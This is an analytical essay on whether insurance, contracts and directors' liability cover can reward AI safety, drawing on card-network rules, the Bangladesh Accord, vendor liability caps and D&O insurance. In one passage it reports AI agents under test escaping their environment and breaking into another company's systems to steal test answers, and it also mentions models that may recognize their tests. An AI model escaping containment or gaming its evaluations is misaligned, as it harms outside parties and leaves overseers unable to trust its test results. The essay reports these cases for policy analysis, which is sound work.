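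An AI agent's permissions are the closest equivalent to the age and walls of a fuel tank, which private insurers in Michigan used to set prices. An insurer can easily check the limits in the agent's settings and logs, and the company can change them. But an agent with a $200 refund limit can still leak customers' records or defame a competitor, and no similar limit caps the harm from a powerful model that criminals can use for any purpose. Charging by permissions also rewards companies for giving an agent less to do, but not for choosing a safer one.

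### A price the insurer will stand behind

Weil argues that, despite these difficulties, an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell. The Geneva Association similarly urges insurers to begin with scenarios and pilot products "instead of waiting for perfect data". Weil and Zhu both cite the early cyber insurers as a precedent, though ransomware later took those insurers by surprise. Frank Schmid, the chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, argues that insurers can judge an AI application by how well it predicts, even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

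The answer is convincing that insurance can exist, but whether it will reward safety depends on how the price changes when a customer takes more care. Suppose the law made the hypothetical developer carry $1 billion of cover, and its insurer could say only that the yearly chance of an accident was between 1% and 4%. A cautious insurer would base the premium on 4% and charge $40 million a year. If the developer then adopted its $10 million safety measure but the evidence for it was weak, the insurer might lower its worst estimate only to 3.5%. That would cut the premium by $5 million, so the developer would be better off without the measure.

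Now suppose the developer could spend another $3 million a year on outside testing that convinced the insurer the chance was at most 1%. The premium would fall to $10 million, and the developer would save $30 million by spending $13 million. Here uncertainty strengthens the incentive, because the developer pays heavily for whatever the insurer can't verify. That supports Weil's claim that high prices would encourage developers to be open. But if a model may be recognizing its tests, or the insurer isn't allowed to examine it, the testing may not convince the insurer to lower the premium, however much the developer spends.

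### Learning from incidents

Shared records of AI failures would help insurers estimate how often failures lead to claims and what they cost. The Stanford AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before, CSIS reports. An insurer can't price a policy from that figure, because nobody knows how many uses of AI those incidents came from. Part of the increase may come from wider use or closer press attention.

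CSIS proposes a national incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. It calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. The database would be based on aviation's reporting system, through which pilots and air traffic controllers confidentially report mistakes and near misses. An insurer can learn as much about a hazard from a near miss as from a crash, and near misses are much more common.

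AIUC wants incident reports to use a common format to record what failed, what harm followed, how long the company took to notice and which safeguard limited the damage. Illinois's 72-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents should get information reported before memories fade and logs disappear, but it will help underwriters only if the reports reach them in a usable form. Reports also need legal protection, or lawyers will keep the useful details out of writing, as they have after cyberattacks.

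*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by the research organization GovAI, cites an encouraging precedent from medicine in its plan for AI insurance. Since the 1980s, the Closed Claims Project, run by American anesthesiologists, has studied malpractice insurers' files on finished cases. It found that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that doctors had noticed too late, which strengthened the case for monitoring every patient's blood oxygen. The insurers' records thus helped to identify a safeguard as well as to set prices. GovAI thinks AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars are possible by 2030, but only if the industry works together on incident data and other shared tools. It also warns that agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes incidents more severe.

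The database would have to be large to show whether certification works. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents caused a claim each year and certification halved that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 certified agents and as many uncertified ones, otherwise similar, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference within a year. A single insurer selling the first policies of this type won't have that many customers for some time.

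## Do contract terms carry safety rules to other firms?

A customer can enforce a safety rule even if it can't price the risk, because it only has to decide whether to keep buying. But the rule has to reach the firm whose conduct matters, which may be several contracts away. Card networks and clothing brands have both tried to pass rules along such chains of contracts.

### Card networks and merchants

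Since 2004, Visa, Mastercard and the other large card networks have required merchants to follow a common set of security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over the internet and testing security regularly. It applies to any merchant or payment processor that accepts, stores or transmits card data, according to Inside Privacy's *Verizon report concludes that industry's compliance with PCI standards remains low*.

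A shop's contract is normally with the bank that processes its card payments, and that bank has a contract with Visa. When a shop breaks Visa's rules, Visa charges the bank, and the bank passes the charge on to the shop. The bank can also stop processing the shop's card payments, which would force many shops to close.

The restaurant chain P.F. Chang's paid such a charge after hackers stole about 60,000 of its customers' card numbers, a breach it discovered in 2014. Mastercard charged the chain's payment processor about $1.9 million. The processor billed P.F. Chang's, which paid so it could keep taking cards. Its cyber insurer refused to reimburse it, and in 2016 a federal court in Arizona sided with the insurer because the policy excluded liabilities that the company had accepted by contract.

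Fines on banks seem to have persuaded merchants to prove their compliance. In late 2006 Visa announced monthly fines for banks whose largest US merchants had not proved compliance by September 2007. The share of these large merchants that had proved it rose from well under half to about three-quarters by the end of 2007. Visa also offered banks bonuses, so the fines were not the only reason.

Passing one assessment is easier than following the rules all year. The telecoms company Verizon has a consulting arm that assesses companies against the standard, and it publishes the share that met every requirement at an interim check, some months before the annual one. Nearly all of these companies had passed an earlier assessment. Only 11.1% were fully compliant in 2013, up from 7.5% the year before, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). The figure for 2014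 was 20%, according to Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment*. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the later ones:

| Year | Companies meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
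| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) blamed the decline after 2016 on business leaders who lacked a long-term strategy. For the 2023 drop, Verizon points to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. That drop may also be partly chance, because the samples are small. The published percentages fit about 34 companies in 2022 and 63 in 2023.

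Full compliance is a harsh measure. A company with 200 controls, each with a 1% chance of lapsing, would have all 200 in place only 13% of the time. The average company in 2023 was missing fewer than one control in 20. Judged by the share of controls in place, the contracts worked fairly well, and better at the end of the period than at the start.

Most of the controls that lapsed were ones that companies have to repeat. In 2023, 90.5% of companies fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit, which mostly requires setting up the software properly. Only 47.6% fully met the requirement to test security regularly, which ranked last in every year from 2014. Testing an AI system after each change is a similar recurring task.

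It is less clear how much the standard reduces theft. Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant at the time of the breach. But 80% of all companies were failing the interim check, so even if compliance made no difference, a sample of ten breached companies would have about a one-in-ten chance of including no compliant ones.

Suppose a merchant earns $1 million a year from card sales, and keeping every control in place all year costs $100,000 more than fixing lapses just before the annual assessment. The merchant gains from letting controls lapse if it thinks the chance of losing card processing for a year as a result is below 10%. The bank would lose the merchant's fees by cutting it off, so it has little reason to look for lapses before a breach. Large merchants generally hire their own assessors, and many small ones only fill in a questionnaire.

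### Clothing brands and factories

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited at least two of its factories under a voluntary code that many European brands used, but did not check whether the building was sound.

The next month brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract that more than 200 companies eventually joined. It covered 2.5 million workers, according to *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* by IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that signed it. The Accord used the brands' fees to hire its own engineers, who inspected about 1,600 factories, and it published their findings. Each factory had to make repairs by set deadlines. The brands promised to ensure that their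 suppliers could afford the repairs and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to arbitration, and courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award.

In 2016 the union federations IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had not made their suppliers repair on time or agreed prices that would let the suppliers pay for repairs. One brand settled in December 2017. The other agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, IndustriALL reported. The brands' names and the exact terms of the first settlement are secret, according to *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The arbitrators closed both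 cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). By then the brands had met all the terms, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

The arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract. The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, a small part of a typical repair bill. Still, two large companies paid because of a safety promise they had made about buildings they did not own, and no regulator was involved.

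A group of North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It also inspected factories and published results. Its members owed duties to one another, but unions had no right to take them to arbitration, which is why critics called it non-binding. The two schemes' own reports allow a rough comparison:

| | Accord | Alliance |
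|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Factories | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Repairs reported complete in 2018 | About 85% (May) | 93% (end of year) |
| Factories cut off by then | About 100 | Almost 180 |

The Alliance did at least as well on these figures, so arbitration can't be the main reason factories made repairs. The comparison may overstate the Alliance's success, because it cut off a much larger share of its factories. If its repair rate leaves those factories out, and they had finished half their repairs, the rate for all its factories would be about 84%. Labor groups allied with the Accord also complained that the Alliance had marked factories as on track when they still lacked safe fire exits. But neither point suggests that the Alliance failed.

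Factories that supplied neither scheme's members did much worse. By 2018, those inspected by the Bangladeshi government had finished well under half of their repairs. They were often smaller and poorer, which explains some of the gap. Firmer evidence comes from a randomized trial that the economist Laura Boudreau ran in 84 Alliance factories. Those where the Alliance enforced a law on worker safety committees complied with it more and did somewhat better on safety measures.

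### What made the terms bite

A contract term is likely to change what a supplier does if someone outside the firm checks compliance, if breaking the term costs more than obeying it, and if some party is willing to impose the penalty. Both Bangladeshi schemes met these conditions for factories. Their engineers did not work for the factories they inspected, and losing every buyer in the scheme would ruin most exporters. The schemes also cut factories off often enough to make the threat believable.

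The Accord went further by applying the same conditions to the brands. A brand that drops a cheap supplier raises its own costs, so it may prefer to wait. The unions didn't have that reason to wait, because they didn't buy or sell clothes. In card payments, by contrast, the penalty is large, but the bank that would have to impose it profits from the merchant.

### Caps on what an AI developer owes

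Limits on vendors' liability work against the safety rules in AI contracts. The standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft generally limit what the vendor owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Large customers can sometimes negotiate higher limits. Suppose a retailer pays $100,000 a year for a model, and the chatbot it builds leads to $10 million in claims. The retailer can recover at most $100,000 from the vendor, or 1% of its loss. If the retailer's insurer excludes AI, the retailer bears almost all of the loss. CSIS concludes that these caps push the remaining risk down to deployers, and from deployers to consumers.

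Vendors have a reason for the caps. A developer can't see most of what its customers do with a model, and a customer that pays a few thousand dollars could use it in a way that causes millions of dollars in losses. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge everyone for the riskiest uses.

But a cap also weakens a rich developer's reason to take care. Suppose the hypothetical developer could pay for its $1 billion accident in full, and the accident would cost each of its 1,000 business customers $1 million. Each customer pays the developer $30,000 a year. Without a cap, the developer's $10 million safety measure, which cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, is worth $15 million a year to it. With a cap of one year's fees, the developer owes at most $30 million after an accident, so the measure is worth only $450,000 a year. The developer then behaves as if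 it had only $30 million of assets.

The customers now have the stronger incentive. The measure saves each of them about $14,550 a year in expected losses, so they would gain by paying the developer an extra $10,000 each to adopt it. They would pay only if they could tell that the developer had really adopted it, and insurers have the same problem. Each customer would also prefer to let the others pay.

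### Protection that depends on a safeguard

Vendors accept some losses beyond the cap if customers meet certain conditions. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its Copilot products, but only if they "used the guardrails and content filters we have built into our products", so a customer that switches off the filters has to pay for its own lawsuit.

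Companies that build their own applications on Microsoft's Azure service must do more. They have to turn on filters that detect copied material and attempts to trick the model, and instruct the model to avoid infringement. They must also test the application for copied output and keep the results to show Microsoft if someone sues. The contract thus passes these safeguards to thousands of companies that Microsoft never inspects. When Microsoft adds a requirement, customers generally have six months to adopt it.

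The safeguards are cheap, so Microsoft's protection against copyright claims does not have to be worth much to make customers adopt them. If a customer has a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million claim, the protection is worth $20,000 a year, probably more than it costs to leave a filter on. Like the cyber insurer Travelers, Microsoft can wait until a claim to check whether the customer met the conditions, so a careless customer may learn too late that it isn't covered. But a software setting leaves a clearer record than an answer on an insurance form.

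Copyright risk is unusually easy to handle this way because the vendor makes the filter and knows roughly what it does. A vendor could do the same for agents by covering mistaken payments only if the customer had kept a spending limit in place, but vendors have been much slower to offer such protection.

### Usage policies and customers' demands

Developers also set usage policies that tell customers what they may not do. These policies are common among AI vendors, according to the law firm commentary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A developer that finds a breach can suspend the account at once, without going to court. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them.

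Suspension is a heavy penalty for a company that has built its product on one model, but a criminal can open another account or download a model that doesn't require an account. Suspension also depends on the developer detecting the breach. Anthropic's commercial service includes safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the version for national security agencies, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

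Large companies often ask AI suppliers for a security audit, a certificate such as AIUC-1 or proof of insurance before they sign a contract. Microsoft requires some of its AI suppliers to hold a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But a hospital that pays $50,000 a year can't dictate terms to one of the few companies that build the strongest models. The party that can walk away from a deal usually sets the rules for the other, regardless of which is better placed to prevent harm.

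### A use restriction against a powerful buyer

The hardest test of a usage policy so far came from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under an Anthropic policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see directly how the department used the model.

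In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company on February 24, 2026, told it that the department had "many other vendors", and gave it until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force it to supply the model without restrictions.

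Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours. Anthropic's agreement with the department had been worth up to $200 million. The company told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about them.

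Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the designation broke the procurement law behind it, though the department remained free to choose another vendor. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. That ruling lets the department remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defense work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights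 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer they were meant to restrain. Similar restrictions now limit the department's use of AI only where another vendor insists on them. A buyer with several suppliers can avoid a safety term by changing supplier, much as the Oakley police escaped their insurer by finding a new one.

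This buyer could also punish the seller in ways that no private customer could. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that developers can't promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. The effect on other developers is hard to observe, since a company that drops a restriction in negotiations has no reason to disclose it. Despite the punishment, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), but a startup that depended on defense contracts could not have afforded to refuse.

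### A victim with no contract

Contract terms give the least protection to those who never signed them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to steal the test answers, according to Rosanes (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. OpenAI's usage policy did not apply, because it governs customers and these were OpenAI's own agents. No contract between the two companies is known to have covered the harm.

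Hugging Face could still sue under ordinary law, and a cap in a customer contract would not normally limit such a claim. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for security research and a full record of what the agents did. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when Jacobs (2026) reported the request in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

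The first lawsuit came from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which sued under California laws on computer access and unfair competition. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The agents did not attack the nonprofit, so it says it was harmed by having to put aside other work to educate regulators and the public about the incident.

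OpenAI's customers could demand that it contain its tests better, but they would be using their bargaining power mainly to protect strangers. The Accord dealt with a similar problem, because garment workers had no contract with the brands. Their unions signed for them and could bring cases on their behalf. AI developers could sign a comparable agreement on how they contain tests, with groups that represent the companies and people whom an escaped agent might harm. Like the Accord, it would need inspectors. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI brought them in, whereas a factory that turned away the Accord's engineers stood to lose every brand that had signed.

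## Whether directors' insurance can enforce a voluntary safety pledge

The leading AI companies have a joint safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but unlike the clothing brands in Bangladesh, they gave no outside group the right to take them to arbitration. David Sacks, who now sits on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could enforce the accord by refusing to cover company directors after a reported safety problem.

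### What the companies signed

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. The six were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

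The document, which is 308 words long according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, describes four layers of controls and audits. First, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should then check that these controls work, followed by an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive the reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

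The signers "believe" that each company "should" do these things. A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies writes in Homeland Security Newswire that any government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly. The text is a little firmer than this criticism suggests, since it also states that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. But the pledge has no legal weight, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

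According to National Law Review, the White House Accord doesn't define "independent auditor", require companies to publish the reports or specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. In October OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Both had promised before the signing to use outside assessors, so the accord may have changed little. The White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies.

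### The threat to directors

Sacks wrote on social media that an insurer could sometimes use a safety issue reported internally under the agreement to deny directors' and officers' (D&O) cover, Hindustan Times reported. D&O insurance pays for lawsuits against the people who run a company over how they ran it. A policy can have three parts:

| Part | Whom it pays for | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
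| Side A | Directors and officers | The company cannot legally reimburse them, or has no money to |
| Side B | The company | It has reimbursed its directors and officers |
| Side C | The company | Investors sue the company itself over its shares |

Sacks's threat depends mainly on Side A cover. Companies usually pay their directors' legal bills, but shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, does not let the company hand that money back to the directors, so without Side A cover they would have to pay from their own savings.

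Nvidia has up to $900 million of Side A cover but no Side B or Side C cover, according to National Law Review's *Nvidia's Insurance Blind Spot* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times report. That is unusual, since more than 80% of public companies in a 2018 survey had all three. Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026) reports that the company may have to use its own cash to pay for lawsuits against it. The policy would still protect its directors in a derivative suit, unless the insurer had grounds to refuse.

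### From an ignored report to a lawsuit

Suppose an outside auditor warns the board committee that a developer's test environment can't contain its AI agents. The committee does nothing, the agents escape and cause enormous damage, and the company's shares collapse. Shareholders could sue the directors for breaching their duty of oversight, which lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware case.

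Directors breach this duty if they never set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. Shareholders must show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. The 1996 court called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, and judges dismiss most such cases early.

Delaware courts have let a few suits over safety oversight proceed. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed one against directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed one against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

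A company that followed the White House Accord would have such a committee, so shareholders could hardly argue that it had no system. But they could use the auditor's report to show that the directors knew of the danger. The law firm Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* says it is plausible that even well-run companies lack the minimum reporting systems for AI because they have adopted it so quickly. *Operational AI Washing*, a survey of the cases by Akerman lawyers in Law360, found no final Delaware decision applying the duty to AI governance.

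Breaking a voluntary pledge may not be enough to make directors liable. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge doubted that directors could be liable for poor oversight of cybersecurity when the company had broken no law. Shareholders would have a better case if an AI developer's own agents had broken into other companies' computers, since that can be a crime.

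Shareholders at some companies may also be unable to bring a derivative suit. Musk's SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas now lets a company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring such a suit.

Investors can more easily sue over what a company told them than over how its board oversaw it. In April 2026 shareholders of Upstart, an online lender, claimed that it misled them about how well its AI lending model worked, according to National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026). An AI developer could face a similar suit if it told investors that its safeguards had passed an independent audit when its committee had received a bad report. They would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, but not that the board failed in its oversight.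 The company would normally pay for such a suit, so the directors would have less to fear from losing cover.

### When an insurer could refuse to pay

Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that D&O policies cover claims made during the policy year. New policies often exclude claims over problems the applicants already knew about. If the committee received the auditor's warning in March and the company bought a policy from a new insurer in June without mentioning it, the insurer could refuse a later claim. If the company already had a policy that began in January and shareholders sued in November, the insurer could not use this exclusion. Renewing with the same insurer often doesn't require a new statement about known problems.

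Courts also read such terms narrowly. A company renewed its policy without telling its insurer that a shareholder had demanded its records. When the shareholder brought a derivative suit, the insurer refused to cover it because the two matters were related. In June 2026 a Delaware judge ruled against the insurer because the exclusion applied only to matters that the company had reported under an earlier policy, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Superior Court Affirms Insurance Coverage Notwithstanding Prior Unreported Related Claim* (2026).

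A company could also lose cover over a false answer in its application, as International Control Services did. Underwriters now ask AI companies for evaluation results and model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and limits. If a policy incorporates these documents, an insurer may treat them as promises and deny a claim when they prove wrong, David Halbreich of the law firm Reed Smith told Help Net Security. But D&O policies usually protect directors who didn't know that a colleague's answer was false, and many Side A policies bar the insurer from cancelling them over the application.

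Nearly all D&O policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which seems to fit directors who consciously ignored a warning. But the exclusion normally applies only after a final court ruling that can't be appealed, and most suits settle first. Shareholders' lawyers have a reason to settle too, since proving bad faith at trial could remove the insurance money that would pay them. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid all of it.

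Directors therefore rarely pay anything themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had done so. Outside directors are not also managers, and they would sit on the White House Accord's committees.

### What the threat is worth to a director

Suppose the hypothetical developer's committee has three outside directors who together own 0.1% of the company. The $10 million safety measure saves the developer $1.5 million a year in expected losses, so its net cost is $8.5 million. The directors' share of that is only $8,500.

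The measure cuts the yearly chance of an accident by 1.5 percentage points. Suppose one accident in ten leads to a case in which the directors owe $20 million. Without insurance, the measure would save them an expected $30,000 a year, well above the $8,500 it costs them. But if their insurer would refuse to pay in only one such case in ten, the measure saves them an expected $3,000, and they have no financial reason to insist on it. The threat of losing cover gives them a reason only if they put the chance of losing it above about 28%.

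Many directors fear personal ruin more than this arithmetic implies, so a smaller chance of losing cover might be enough to sway them. Even the certain loss of cover would not sway a founder on the board who owned 20% of the company, because the measure would cost that founder $1.7 million a year. The White House Accord's requirement that the committee be independent is therefore important, but a founder with enough votes may be able to replace its members.

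### Who gets the money

People harmed by the escaped agents would get nothing directly from a derivative suit, because the damages go to the company and benefit its shareholders. These victims would have to sue the company or its directors. D&O policies usually exclude claims for injury and property damage. Those claims fall under general liability insurance, where AI exclusions are now spreading.

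Victims may benefit from directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance if the accident bankrupts the developer. A bankruptcy trustee can take over the company's claims against its directors and use the proceeds to pay creditors, including people with valid claims for the harm. The D&O policy might be one of the few sources of money left, so an insurer that denied cover would punish the directors but also leave less money for the victims.

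### Whether D&O insurers watch their customers

In the mid-2000s the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and corporate risk managers about directors' and officers' insurance. In *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007) they reported that underwriters tried to judge how well a company was run and to charge badly run companies more. But in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) they found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor or improve a company once they had sold the policy. Baker and Griffith thought this was most likely because managers choose the cover, partly for their own protection, and don't want an insurer interfering in how they run the company.

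Baker and Griffith's interviews with underwriters are about 20 years old, and most of the lawsuits that insurers worried about then concerned misleading financial statements. An insurer might find an auditor's report on a specific safety failure easier to act on. But the underwriters also said they cared more about managers' character and the company's culture than about formal structures. A company might therefore get little credit from insurers for setting up the committee that the White House Accord describes.

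Insurers currently have little power to be strict. Matthew Kerman, a D&O insurance broker, said in a January 2026 Lowenstein Sandler podcast, *New Year, New D&O Insurance Trends*, that many insurers had entered the market over the previous two to three years and that competition had pushed premiums down. A developer whose insurer asked uncomfortable questions could probably switch to another.

### Whether boards would avoid the evidence

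Sacks's threat could discourage the thorough audits that the White House Accord is meant to produce, because an insurer can't accuse directors of hiding a problem that nobody told them about. A committee that hires a demanding auditor creates evidence that the insurer and shareholders could use against the directors. If it orders a narrow review instead, it can truthfully say it knew of nothing. Lawyers kept investigators' findings out of writing after cyberattacks for a similar reason.

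Directors who avoid audits altogether risk liability, because having no reporting system breaches the Caremark duty. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on appropriate reports, as National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* explains. Reed Smith's *AI in the boardroom* adds that directors' liability depends on how boards authorize, oversee and document the use of AI. This gives directors a reason to record how they dealt with a warning.

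Directors therefore gain from an audit, especially a reassuring one. Since the company chooses its own auditor, it could look for a lenient one, as Weil fears developers would do with licensed certifiers. Boards would most likely still commission audits but limit their scope or have lawyers run them.

Even a good auditor may depend on what employees are willing to report. In October 2026 three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

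### What would make the threat stronger

Insurers could ask at every renewal for the committee's audit reports and a record of what the company did about each finding. Directors would then have a reason to be candid, because an insurer that had seen a warning could not later claim that they had concealed it. The insurer could also set a deadline for fixing a serious problem and refuse to cover claims arising from it until the company had fixed it. As with a classification society's repair order, the directors would know in advance what they had to do to keep their cover.

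PropertyCasualty360's *AI Risks and D&O Insurance* (2026) reports that some insurers have responded to AI by demanding governance disclosures, raising premiums and adding exclusions. Snape's *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (2026) reports that companies preparing to go public face particularly close questions about their AI claims. None of these accounts mentions an insurer asking for the White House Accord's audit reports, though the agreement is only two months old.

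Insurers could also weaken the threat by excluding AI from D&O policies altogether, as W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion does. Hunton's *The AI Impact on D&O Insurance*, a law firm's guide for finance chiefs, says major insurers are introducing broad exclusions because they can't price AI risk. Blanket exclusions like these would not reward directors for fixing what an auditor found.

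## When the losses are too large to insure

Some AI losses could be too large for even willing insurers to cover. A single accident might do more harm than the developer and its insurer together could pay for. A fault in a widely used model might instead cause thousands of claims in the same week, each small enough to insure on its own. Covering an enormous accident requires more money behind the policy, while the problem with a shared fault is that too many customers depend on the same model.

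### Why more customers don't help

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects 10 claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, meaning one company's loss doesn't make another's more likely, most years bring between 4 and 16 claims. The insurer needs about $19 million to be 99.5% sure of paying everyone, the standard under European rules.

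Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and their only risk is a fault in that model, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The expected loss is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs the full $1 billion to be 99.5% sure of covering its claims. Adding customers makes independent losses more predictable, but adding 1,000 more who use the same model would only raise the possible loss to $2 billion.

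If investors want 8% a year on the capital they put at risk, the insurer has to add about $700 to each customer's $10,000 premium when losses are independent, and about $79,000 when they share a cause. A shared cause therefore raises the price of the policy from about 1% of its limit to about 9%.

The 99.5% standard can also miss a shared fault completely. If the fault had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing each year, an insurer could meet the standard without holding any money against it, and would go bankrupt if the fault appeared.

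Insurers have already faced a milder event of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which models outages for insurers, estimated that the crash cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would pay at most a fifth of that. Because policies had low limits and waiting periods, customers bore most of the loss.

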